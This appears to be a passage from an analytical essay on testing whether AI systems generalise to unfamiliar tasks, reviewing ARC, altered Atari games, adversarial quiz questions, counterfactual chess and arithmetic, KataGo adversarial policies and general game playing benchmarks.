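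The starting state matters because it includes whatever the developers put there. Suppose an engineer solves a puzzle from an intelligence test and writes the method into a program. The puzzle is in one sense new to the program, but the engineer worked out how to solve it. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof. He therefore asks whether a situation is new to both the system and its developers. If the developers have already built in the solution, generalisation difficulty falls to zero and the task adds nothing to the system's score, however well it performs. Every clue in the match was new to Watson, for instance, but its engineers had prepared it for clues of that kind.

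In practice, nobody can calculate these quantities exactly. For a language model trained on much of the internet, it is hard to estimate even roughly how much of a given solution the model had already learned. Chollet concedes that fully measuring prior knowledge is generally impractical and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), tries to control for both prior knowledge and training data. It consists of coloured-grid puzzles, each with about three worked examples, and relies on basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. He kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, uses games without instructions.

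ARC also has to meet the standard of construct validity. Chollet wrote in 2019 that it had not yet done so, because nobody had shown that its scores predict performance at anything else. His definition of intelligence has also been questioned. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning new skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all intelligence is. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one, and efficient learning matters in unexpected situations whether or not it counts as intelligence.

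### Is any test really new?

Whether a test is new depends on the player. Novelty also wears off, because a puzzle that is new this year may be widely posted online by next year. In their paper on novel games, Ying and colleagues call a game's novelty "ephemeral" for this reason.

The same is true of people. Chollet cites a theorem that no problem-solving method beats any other on average across all possible problems, so every learner has to be better suited to some problems than to others. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map. When researchers ask for the longest route instead, people do worse than a simple rule that always picks the farthest remaining point. Only one word of the task has changed, but human navigation hasn't prepared them for the new problem. People would therefore not count as "able to handle the new" if that meant being able to handle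 anything at all.

A test can be new to particular players at a particular time, which is enough for most purposes, though the objection rules out a test that is new to everyone forever. A tester can state what the players knew beforehand, give people and machines the same amount of practice, and count how many attempts each needs. To keep the test new, Ying and colleagues propose continually producing new games, which ordinary people must be able to learn.

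Chollet points out that if one fixed program generates all the new tasks, developers can work out how it operates or train on as many of its tasks as they like, and the tasks are then new only in detail. Making tasks that are new in more than detail requires new ideas from another source, such as human designers. Contamination is also a problem, because outsiders may not be able to tell how new a task was to a given model. They can still report that the task was unpublished when the model took the test, a weaker claim that others can check.

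### Does it matter how a system got its skill?

A company that wants its invoices sorted may not care whether the software learned efficiently or had ten million examples. Chollet agrees that performance on a task is "a perfectly appropriate and effective measure of success" when the task as first specified is all that anyone wants done. Efficient learning also doesn't make up for poor performance, since a system that learns quickly but still gets half the invoices wrong is of no use, whatever its score on Chollet's measure.

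Developers can also reduce some of the uncertainty by adding training and tests for many of the cases that used to fall outside the format. Suppose only 5 percent of cases remain outside instead of 20, and the system still scores 90 percent on everything inside. Overall success now lies between 85.5 and 90.5 percent, a range of 5 points instead of 20, even though the system may be no better at learning. This is the strongest argument for broad training, and it explains why a user might reasonably prefer a model that has seen nearly everything to one that adapts well but has seen little.

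But if some invoices will arrive in a form that nobody planned for, or a new tax rule takes effect overnight, the company needs to know *s* for those cases. How the system got its skill is indirect evidence about *s*. Skill learned from examples of one format gives little reason to expect success in another, though a broadly trained model could do better or worse than its history suggests. The company would learn more by changing the invoices in ways the developers did not prepare for and counting how many the system still gets right.

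## Experiments that change a familiar task

### Measuring the effect of one change

Suppose the company gives its software 100 ordinary invoices, and the software sorts 90 of them correctly. Someone then moves the tax figure on each invoice from the bottom line to a separate column and runs the same 100 again. This time the software sorts 60 correctly. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so the drop of 30 is due to the new position of the tax figure, and perhaps a little to chance.

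Researchers test how a system copes outside the format of its usual tests by measuring its performance on the original task, changing one thing and measuring again. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) applies this method to programs trained by reinforcement learning. It changes only the rules that decide what each action does, while what the program sees and the actions it can take stay the same. If the display changed as well, either change could have caused a lower score.

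A fall in the score doesn't show why the change mattered. The software may have learned to treat whatever stands on the bottom line as the tax, or the new layout may confuse anybody. Human clerks can help to tell these apart. If the clerks drop from 95 correct to 65, they lose as many invoices as the software does, and the new layout is probably just harder. If they drop from 95 to 94, the software has lost 29 more than they have:

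(90 − 60) − (95 − 94) = 29

Even this comparison can mislead, because some things are hard for machines and easy for people, or the reverse. The evidence is more convincing when the change makes the task easier for people but the machine does worse.

When a rule is stated, the tester also has to check that the system understood the change. A model that misunderstands "base 9" will get its sums wrong even if it can carry a digit. The tester can usually check by asking a simple question that anyone who understands the new rule could answer. The video-game programs described next receive no instructions, so for them every change in the game is a hidden one.

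### Breakout and other Atari games

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained a program on the standard game with A3C, then a leading reinforcement learning method, and tested it on altered versions without further training. One version raised the paddle by a few pixels, and another put a solid wall in the middle of the screen. In a third, the target was a group of bricks that reappeared somewhere else after each hit. A fourth had no bricks, and the player had to keep three balls in the air.

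Kansky and colleagues compared A3C with their own program, the Schema Network. It learns rules of cause and effect between objects, such as what happens when a ball meets a brick, and plans by working backwards from a reward. The Schema Network needs a list of the objects on the screen, so they also trained a version of A3C that received this information. The table gives average scores per game.

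| Version | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.33 |
| Raised paddle | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Middle wall | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Moving target | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Juggling | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

A3C did much worse than the Schema Network on every altered version, but the table omits A3C's score on the standard game, so we can't tell from it how far A3C fell. The Schema Network's scores also show that the versions are not equally rewarding, since it dropped from 36 to 21 on the moving target even though it had learned how the ball and paddle work. Kansky and colleagues write that people have no trouble with such variations, but they did not test any people.

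*Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) compares a network's scores on Breakout before and after changes that should not matter much to a human player. The network scored over 400 points on the ordinary game and at most 3 on the changed versions. It had trained for 60 million frames, against 200,000 for the A3C program, so the problem was not limited to programs with little practice.

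These results are now old, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) repeats the idea on a larger scale and controls better for difficulty. It alters Atari games, mostly in ways that should make them easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in the altered version all the cars have stopped.

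In their Pong example, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the computer opponent's paddle moves up and down with the ball, so a program can learn to judge the ball's height from that paddle. The altered version keeps the opponent still while the ball travels towards the program. This does not hurt a player who watches the ball, but trained programs did worse.

About 130 people took part in an online study covering 15 games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. People improved on 13 of the 15 games, got slightly worse on one and got clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout. Among the learning methods that work directly from the screen image, IMPALA lost the least performance, but it still lost more than half on 10 of the 15 games.

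This is good evidence that the programs relied on shortcuts, because added difficulty can't explain why a player does worse when the cars stop moving. The size of the gap is less certain. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 altered games partly because most programs did badly on them, so 10 out of 15 is not an estimate of the rate for altered games in general. The people could also learn during their 15 minutes on the new version, while the programs were no longer learning. A program can also still play well after a large drop in performance. Across a wider set of altered games, IMPALA's average stayed above that of human experts.

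The results also depended on the kind of program. Changes of colour hardly affected programs that first identify the objects on the screen. One such type, which chooses actions using decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions), had its performance fall by less than 30 percent on 9 of the 15 games. Most changes to gameplay still caused problems for these object-based programs.

All of these programs learned a single game by trial and error. Their failures show that a program can score highly even when its skill is brittle, but these failures are weak evidence about models with broad training.

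### Quiz questions written to defeat machines

Researchers have tried something close to Baker's proposal that the *Jeopardy!* writers change their clues to beat Watson. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) asked trivia enthusiasts to write questions that people could answer but machines would get wrong. The questions were for Quizbowl, an academic competition in which each question runs for several sentences, from obscure clues to easy ones, and a player may interrupt as soon as they know the answer.

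As the writers typed, the screen showed the machine's five best guesses and highlighted the words that had led to them. One writer began a question about Johannes Brahms with the name Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the machine answered correctly because the name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page. The writer replaced the name with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and the machine switched to Chopin. The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions this way. In a sample of 100, the most common trick was rewording familiar clues (38 percent), followed by using clues that no machine had seen (26 percent) and writing questions that needed several steps of reasoning (25 percent).

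To check whether the new questions were simply harder, Wallace and colleagues mixed 60 of them with 60 from a national high school championship and read them to experienced players. The players got 89.7 percent of the new questions right and 84.2 percent of the championship questions, a difference that could be due to chance. They also buzzed in earlier on the new questions.

The machines did much worse. This is unsurprising when writers kept rewriting questions until the machine they were playing against failed. The stronger evidence comes from a machine that the writers never saw, whose accuracy on complete questions fell from 54.1 to 32.4 percent. In live play, a system from the company Studio Ousia had beaten a team of human experts 475–200 on regular questions. It lost 300–30 to a team of similar strength on questions written against a different machine.

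Even so, the questions exposed weaknesses in particular methods. Questions written to fool a search-based system also fooled neural networks, but those written to fool a neural network hardly affected the search-based system.

Later contests used language models. In *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024), the ratio of the best human team's correct answers to the computer team's was 79 to 21. Some human teams, but no machines, answered 90 of the questions correctly. Nobody answered another 73, so those questions can't show a difference between people and machines. Badly written questions are also a problem. For *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024), eight groups of trivia experts each played 30 questions against models. The organisers then removed the questions that the experts had criticised, for instance as ill-posed, which left 182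 of the 240.

The gap looks smaller in the latest contest. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players competed in mixed teams with 16 AI systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions were meant to be hard for both people and AI. People were wrong on 20.0 percent of their buzzes, and the AI players on 29.4 percent. For example, when one question began with a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, an AI player interrupted with "Willy Wonka" at 90 percent confidence instead of the correct answer, Christ.

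The contest was an imperfect comparison between people and machines. Teams could silence an AI teammate that kept making mistakes, and the AI systems' accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 percent. The models were also well behind the best available when the results appeared. But the contest does show that people could still write quiz questions that led fairly recent models to give confident wrong answers, though less reliably than in 2018.

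### Counterfactual tasks

A counterfactual task keeps a familiar procedure but changes an assumption behind it. Wu, Qiu and colleagues popularized the approach in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). In one of their 11 tasks, language models added two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" stands for nine.

Adding 35 and 48 takes the same procedure in base 9 as in ordinary arithmetic, but the answer is different. In ordinary arithmetic, 5 + 8 makes 13, so we write 3 and carry 1, and the answer is 83. In base 9, thirteen is one nine and four left over, so we write 4 and carry 1, and the answer is 84. A model that has learned how carrying works should manage both sums, while one that has mostly memorized the results of ordinary sums will tend to answer 83 in base 9 too.

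To check that they understood the base, the models also had to say which number comes after a given one (in base 9, 20 comes after 18). GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, solved nearly all the sums in base 10 and clearly fewer in base 9. In the chess task, the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares, and the models had to judge whether a short sequence of opening moves was legal. They again did worse than with the normal arrangement. Across the tasks, the models usually did better than chance under the changed assumption but worse than under the usual one, so only some of what they had learned carried over.

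People would probably also be slower and less accurate in base 9 at first, but a person who knows how carrying works can get the sum right by going slowly. The results therefore show most clearly how models perform without extra time. The models of 2023 were much less able to work slowly than current ones, which often write out long chains of intermediate steps, so their base 9 scores are a poor guide to models of 2026.

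Atomic chess, a newer test, uses the usual board and pieces, but a capture sets off an explosion that also removes neighbouring pieces. In *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, Co and Konuganti gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the same 200 positions under both sets of rules and measured how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning. On average, the reduction was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under the atomic rules as under the standard ones.

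The most common fault in the models' written reasoning was that a model applied the explosion rule correctly at one point, but the result did not affect its choice of move.

Co and Konuganti chose positions where good moves in ordinary chess conflict with the new rule, so the figures are close to the worst case. Mistakes may also do more damage in atomic chess, since a single explosion next to a king can end the game. Still, the result shows that recent frontier models do not handle every stated rule change as just another instruction, contrary to the argument from broad training.

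### Chess positions graded by familiarity

A test can keep the rules the same and change only how familiar the situation is. Chess suits such a test because, as *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) points out, public texts contain so much opening theory and so many annotated games that a model may play a standard position well from memory. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) sorted positions into three groups of 500 by how likely a model was to have seen something similar.

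Each familiar position occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. For the intermediate group, a program played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal start and kept the position only if the database did not contain it. These positions look strange, but most pieces are still on the board and the pawns are near their usual places. For the unfamiliar group, a program placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

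Each model received a position as a line of text and had to name the best move. Stockfish, a strong chess program, then calculated how much the move had worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns). An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, the maximum for any move. Pleiss and colleagues recorded illegal moves separately, since the rules for legal moves are the same in every position. The table shows the percentage of illegal moves.

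| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5 (2025), minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5 (2025), moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025), minimal reasoning | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), no extended reasoning | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

The models gave every move in two notations. The figures for the GPT models use one notation, and those for Gemini and Claude use the other. Switching notations changes the overall rates of the three GPT models without extended reasoning by only about four to six points. Claude's 72.0 percent includes many answers that reached a length limit before naming a move. Without those answers, its rate was 54.3 percent.

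The quality of legal moves fell as well. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost an average of 26 centipawns per legal move in familiar positions, 292 in intermediate ones and 537 in unfamiliar ones. In unfamiliar positions, none of the GPT models without extended reasoning did better than choosing legal moves at random.

Pleiss and colleagues emphasise that newer models improved mainly in familiar positions. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the average loss (counting illegal moves) fell by 71 percent in familiar positions, 35 percent in intermediate ones and 9 percent in unfamiliar ones. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, it fell by 70, 11 and 6 percent. They conclude that gains outside familiar positions are shrinking with each generation.

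That conclusion depends on tests in which reasoning, the main improvement in GPT-5, was almost switched off. With moderate reasoning, its rate of illegal moves in unfamiliar positions dropped from 65.0 to 12.4 percent, and its average loss fell by about 65 percent. In intermediate positions, its average loss fell by 85 percent, more than in familiar ones. GPT-5 produced about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each unfamiliar position, compared with 3,400 for a familiar one. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorised knowledge, because each extra token helped less in unfamiliar positions. But the figures are equally consistent with the view that working out a move takes longer than remembering one.

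They also note that reasoning raised the ratio of GPT-5's average loss in unfamiliar positions to its loss in familiar ones from 16 to 25. Play improved in both, but the ratio grew because the loss in familiar positions became very small. Lc0, a specialised chess program used for comparison, made no illegal moves, but its loss in its worst group of positions was about 14 times that in its best. A large part of the decline in move quality may therefore come from positions in which any mistake does serious damage.

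Illegal moves are better evidence, and Pleiss and colleagues rely on them most. But here too the groups differ in more than familiarity. The side to move was in check in 54 percent of the unfamiliar positions but only 0.4 percent of the familiar ones. A player in check must deal with the attack on its king at once. In one unfamiliar position, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tried to capture a piece with its knight instead of responding to a check. With moderate reasoning, it responded to the check with a legal move, but the move gave up a winning advantage.

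Depending on the model, between 57 and 97 percent of the illegal moves in unfamiliar positions were made while the model was in check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made an illegal move in 22 percent of the unfamiliar positions where it was in check, and in about 1 percent of the other unfamiliar positions. Even when GPT-4o was not in check, its rate of illegal moves rose from 33 percent in intermediate positions to 52 percent in unfamiliar ones.

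The study did not test human players on the same positions. Pleiss and colleagues expect that people would play slower and perhaps worse on a scrambled board but would still follow the rules. They cite an experiment in which novices and experts had to detect checks on boards with either the usual symbols or unfamiliar letters. Error rates stayed below 1 percent in both cases. That task was much simpler than choosing a move on a crowded board described in a line of text, so the result supports their expectation but does not confirm it.

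The study is therefore strong evidence that language models with little or no reasoning follow the rules of chess less reliably on strange boards. The problem looks narrower for models that reason at length. Their remaining errors are largely mishandled checks, and nobody has yet shown how many of these errors would persist if the models reasoned more or the board were presented differently.

### When the best strategy changes

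A player can understand a new rule perfectly and still lose by playing too much as it did before. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) separates the question of whether a player still makes valid moves in an unfamiliar setting from whether it changes its approach when the old one no longer works well.

In ordinary chess, giving up a queen for a defended pawn is nearly always a blunder. In atomic chess, the same capture wins if the pawn stands next to the enemy king, because it blows up the king. Someone with years of practice at protecting the queen may take longer than a beginner to see this.

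In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan measured how often this sort of reversal happens. They built chess-playing programs with different combinations of 11 strategic features and had them play tournaments under seven variants of the rules. They measured each feature's importance with the Banzhaf power index, a measure from voting theory that counts how often adding one member to a group changes the outcome. Six of the 11 features helped in some variants and hurt in others. The most valuable feature differed in five of the seven variants.

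They also trained a program on one variant and then had it start another with what it had learned, for all 42 possible ordered pairs. The earlier learning helped when the two games had a similar structure. When the first game had an inverted objective, such as losing pieces instead of keeping them, the program reliably did worse than if it had started from scratch.

This matches a DeepMind study, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and Kramnik, 2020), in which the program learned nine altered versions of chess from scratch and the values of the pieces differed between versions. Because AlphaZero learned each version separately, this is evidence about the games, not about the program's ability to adapt.

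A player may score lower after a rule change because it did not understand the rule, or because it understood the rule but trusted strategies that no longer apply. Gu and Yuan tested the second possibility by giving GPT-4o descriptions of the rules and asking it to rank the features by importance. Its rankings had a correlation of only 0.08 with the correct ones, little better than random guessing, and it tended to overrate what matters in standard chess. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better, but the test usefully supplements a simple check of comprehension.

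A chess master who switches to one of these variants would also bring some habits that are wrong under the new rules, and a fair comparison would have to give the master and the machine the same chance to discover which ones.

### Unusual opponents: the case of KataGo

The experiments so far altered the task or used unusual questions or positions. In an experiment with Go, a board game in which two players surround territory and capture each other's stones, the rules and the board stayed the same and only the opponent was unusual. KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and kept whatever worked.

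The adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It won by steering the game towards a rare kind of position that KataGo misjudged, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo then did not act to save a large group of stones until it was too late. The strategy was simple enough for human experts to learn and use without a computer's help, and it also worked against other leading Go programs.

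KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested this repair and two others, training KataGo against a series of new adversaries and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some of the repairs stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three repairs, often with variations on the same basic idea.

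Searching for a system's weakest point tests something different from changing a rule, because a tester usually picks a rule change without knowing where the system is weak. A search may find a weakness even if it would come up in only one ordinary game in a million. KataGo's results against normal opponents therefore measured its average strength accurately but did not reveal the flaw. The quiz questions of Wallace and colleagues fall somewhere in between, since their writers could see the machine's guesses but still had to produce questions that seemed ordinary to people.

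KataGo meets new positions in almost every game and plays nearly all of them superbly. But people who stand to gain from a system's mistakes can carry out this kind of search themselves, and the system's average performance then offers little protection.

### What causes the failures

When two versions of a task differ in one respect, a lower score on the second shows that the difference caused it. The Pong experiment goes further because the altered game removes the cue that the program was suspected of using. When language models score lower, people usually suspect that the models lacked practice with similar cases. The direct way to test this explanation is to change the training. Changing the test alone can't establish it, because unfamiliar cases tend to differ from familiar ones in other ways too, as the checks in the chess study show.

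Marosi and Antal (2026) experimented with small chess models in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. One model read complete games but was not trained to predict moves for a player in check. When it later had to answer a check, it gave about half of its probability to moves that left the king in check, compared with 2 percent for a model with normal training. Here the missing training clearly caused the rule-breaking.

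However, the same model was surprisingly good at choosing among the legal replies. When there was more than one, it ranked the move actually played first among them in 64 percent of positions, compared with 68 percent for the normally trained model and 30 percent by chance. Marosi and Antal then trained models only on games without any checks. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move actually played above the other legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of cases, compared with 68 to 71 percent for normally trained models.

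So practice with the rest of chess taught these models much of how to answer a check well, but not that they had to answer it. This partly supports both sides of the argument about broad training. The models were tiny by current standards and knew only chess, and a large model that has read the rules in plain language may have other ways to learn what practice didn't teach it.

The altered-task design has another limit, which better controls can't remove. Every altered task has a familiar original, which can hurt or help performance. Old habits can interfere, as when a model adds 35 and 48 in base 9 and answers 83, the correct answer in base 10. A completely unfamiliar task would involve no such habit. But a model that succeeds in base 9 also benefits from already knowing what addition is and how to carry. A system might therefore do badly on altered chess and quite well on a game that resembles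 nothing it knows, or the other way round. Testing this requires games that are new to the player from the start.

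## Games whose rules are disclosed only at the start

Around 1990, programs that played chess or checkers owed most of their skill to people who had analysed the game beforehand. Pell (1992), in *METAGAME*, argued that this made it hard to tell how general their methods were. He proposed a contest in which programs would receive the rules of games that nobody had seen and then play them against one another. A publicly available program would generate the games from a class that everyone knew in advance.

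Pell built such a generator, described in *METAGAME in symmetric chess-like games*. It produces games from a class that includes chess, checkers and shogi (Japanese chess), varying features such as the size of the board and how the pieces move. Programmers could therefore prepare for chess-like games in general, but not for the particular game their program would play. Pell also wrote a player, METAGAMER. According to *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (1993), the knowledge he gave it was useful in games he had not known beforehand. In chess and checkers, it derived from general principles some strategies that other programmers coded by hand.

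### How a general game playing match works

Researchers now call this field general game playing. Michael Genesereth's group at Stanford University began an annual competition in 2005, with a first prize of $10,000. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes the goal as building systems that learn to play a wide variety of games skilfully, given only the rules.

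Before a match, the organiser chooses a game and sets two time limits, one giving players a little time to study the rules and one for each move. A central program called the game manager then sends every player the rules. The players must study them and choose their moves without human help. On each step, every player sends a move within the time limit, and the manager works out the new position. In a game with turns, the player who is waiting sends a move that does nothing.

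The program receives the rules as a list of logical sentences in a formal language. They specify who is playing, how the game starts, which moves are legal, how a move changes the position, when the game ends and how many points (from 0 to 100) each player gets. From this list, a program that has never played the game can work out every legal move in any position and what each one leads to.

Tic-tac-toe has only about 5,000 positions, so a program can check them all, but chess has far too many, and a program must choose a move without checking how every line of play ends. Winning programs came to do this by simulation. They try a move, finish the game with random moves for both sides, record the result and repeat this thousands of times. Monte Carlo tree search, the usual form of the method, directs later simulations towards moves that have so far gone well for the side making them.

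### Tic-tac-toe in reverse

In reversed tic-tac-toe, the first player to get three in a row loses. The formal rules of the ordinary game include `goal(white, 100) <= line(x)`, which means that White, who plays crosses, gets 100 points if there is a line of crosses. In the reversed game, a line of crosses gives White 0 points and Black 100, and a line of noughts does the opposite. Only these scores change. The legal moves are the same, a line still ends the game, and a full board without a line is still a draw.

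Suppose White is to move in this position, where only the right-hand column is free:

```
X  X  .
X  O  .
O  O  .
```

| White's move | Ordinary game | Reversed game |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | White completes the top row and wins | White completes the top row and loses |
| Middle right | Black completes a line and wins | Black has to complete a line and loses |
| Bottom right | Black takes the top right and wins | Black takes the middle right, then White has to complete the top row and loses |

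A search program that reads the new scores gets the results in the right-hand column of the table and plays middle right. Random simulation leads to the same choice. In the ordinary game, the three moves win 100, 0 and 50 percent of the simulated games, and in the reversed game they win 0, 100 and 50 percent. The 50 percent is too high, because a good opponent would always find the winning reply, but tree search lowers it as it runs more simulations.

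A program that learned ordinary tic-tac-toe by reinforcement learning would do badly in the reversed game, where completing a row loses, if it chose moves from its training alone. Because training rewarded it for completing rows, it would complete one as soon as it could and lose. It would need many reversed games before its weights shifted. Some of its habits would still work. Taking the centre first is safe in the reversed game too, since the first player can then answer every move by taking the square directly opposite and never has to complete a line. The program might therefore open sensibly and lose a few moves later.

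AlphaZero, which combines a learned network with search, is a less clear case. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* claims that a game it had not learned would leave it "completely flummoxed". *Learning to Play* (2026) says more specifically that people design the network's input and output by hand for each game, whereas general game playing programs generate theirs from the rules. Reversed tic-tac-toe has the same board and moves as the ordinary game, so the old network would still fit. Given the new scoring, the search would probably find middle right in the position above, because every line of play ends within three moves. In a longer game, the search would have to rely on the network's estimates of unfinished positions, which would still be based on the old scoring.

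### Does search count as adapting?

The searching program adjusts immediately to a stated rule change, with no new data and no help from a programmer who knew the change was coming. Critics who say that machines only repeat what their builders prepared should count this as a success. The result also shows that a complete and exact statement of the rules can be enough for good play, even if the program understands nothing else.

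But rules outside such competitions rarely come in that form. A *Jeopardy!* host would announce a new way of scoring in English, and someone would have to translate the announcement into logic before the program could use it. The program also needs a fast, accurate simulator of what happens next. *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, an article from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, points out that most modern video games don't provide one at scale, and neither does the real world. A company facing a new tax rule can't play out thousands of random tax years to see which way of sorting invoices works best.

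A program that only searches also gains nothing from experience, so it has little of the efficient learning that Chollet wants to measure. His formula does not settle whether that is a fault. The programmers gave it a very general method, which counts as prior knowledge, but not the solution to any particular game.

Language models can do some of the work that programmers used to do. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), the models devise a search program meant to work across many games. They also use each game's rules to write heuristics for it, such as which moves to try first and how promising an unfinished position is. The search still runs as ordinary code.

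### The Gardner test

The Scientific American article proposes giving an AI system the rules of a strategy game in English, rather than in the formal language, when the game begins. The system would then have to play without human help. The test is named after Martin Gardner, who wrote about variations on tic-tac-toe in the magazine almost 70 years ago. It could start with games from the Stanford competitions, such as Connect Four and Hex, and add games that Gardner wrote about. A system that did not follow every rule exactly would fail the whole test.

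How strict that last condition is depends on the length of the test. Suppose the system has to make 20 moves in each of 100 games, or 2,000 moves in all. If it breaks a rule on average once in 1,000 moves, its chance of passing is:

0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135

The same system would pass a test of a single 20-move game 98 percent of the time. A pass therefore means little unless the tester reports how many moves the system made.

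Most people would also fail a long test. In *LLMs as Rules Oracles* (Peper, Gandra and colleagues, 2026), three students who play board games as a hobby answered questions about pictured games, with the rulebook available. On questions that required applying a rule, 89.1 percent of their answers were right. A wrong answer is not quite the same as an illegal move, but the result suggests that human players don't follow rules perfectly either.

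Rules written in English can also leave it unclear what counts as breaking them. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) checked the rulebooks for *GENSTRAT*, a test with computer-generated card games, and found that 12 misstated when a hidden cost is deducted. Other rulebooks left out details that only the game software specified. A player could follow such a rulebook exactly and still do something the software does not allow.

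The condition makes more sense where a single breach can do great damage. The Scientific American article cites military rules of engagement and digital money with built-in rules about who may transfer it. With digital money, though, ordinary software can check each transfer and refuse an illegal one. It would be more informative to report how often a system attempts an illegal move and, separately, how well it plays when software blocks such moves. Pleiss and colleagues reported the two separately in their chess study. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning would have met the Gardner condition in familiar positions but failed it on the scrambled boards.

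### Generated games with written rules

In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's language model o1 invent two-player games. It wrote 1,000 rulebooks and then a program to run each game. Several rounds of filtering left 126 games, which form the collection gg-bench. In one game, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. They can't claim a square next to one already claimed, and the first to leave the other without a move wins.

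For each game, Verma and colleagues trained opponents by reinforcement learning and saved copies at four points during training. They matched these copies against each other, picked the pair with the most one-sided results and used the loser as the model's opponent. They dropped any game in which no copy won more than 80 percent of its matches against another. This ensured that a player could beat the chosen opponent, and the stronger copies won 91 percent of their matches against it on average.

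The language model received the rules, the current position and a list of valid moves with their meanings. It played each game 30 times.

| Model | Games won |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5% |
| o3-mini | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.5% |
| o1 | 36.3% |

The three reasoning models listed at the bottom of the table won more than three times as often as the others. They still lost most of their games, but their opponents had practised each game for up to a million steps and simulated 100 continuations before each move, while the language models had only read the rules. A person playing an unfamiliar game against a practised player would also expect to lose at first. The games may have suited o1 somewhat, since it wrote them.

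Losses like these need not come from unfamiliar rules. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tests models on Connect Four, a game they surely know, under the standard rules. Three frontier models won all their games against an opponent that moved at random, but none won any of its 10 games against a program using Monte Carlo tree search. They lost after about 10 moves on average, although a player who makes no mistakes can last at least 20. The models might plan ahead just as poorly in an unfamiliar game, so a low score there would not show that they had trouble with the new rules.

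*GENSTRAT* tests much newer models, with very different results. Its software generates two-player card games with betting, in which each player sees only some of the cards. One game uses eight cards, the tens, jacks, queens and kings of two suits. Each player gets three cards and may peek at one of the opponent's, with a 50 percent chance of having to pay a chip. At the end, a hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 points for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king.

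Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 varied games and had 12 language models play one another in 40,412 matches. A model received the rulebook at the start and, on every turn, the information it was entitled to and a list of legal actions. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier ones. The two models played each deal twice, swapping seats, to cancel out luck. GPT-6 Astra, which joined the tournament in September 2026, had the highest rating, and Llama 3.3 70B had by far the lowest. The expected difference between them was about 3.3 chips per game. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the next three models was too small to be certain.

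Ratings only compare the models with each other, so Shadarevian and colleagues also calculated perfect play for 27 of the games. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect play means an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. A player who takes each seat in turn against an opponent playing this way can at best break even on average. The five frontier models they tested broke even (−0.004 chips per deal), while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. Against this opponent, 99.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's decisions were as good as any alternative.

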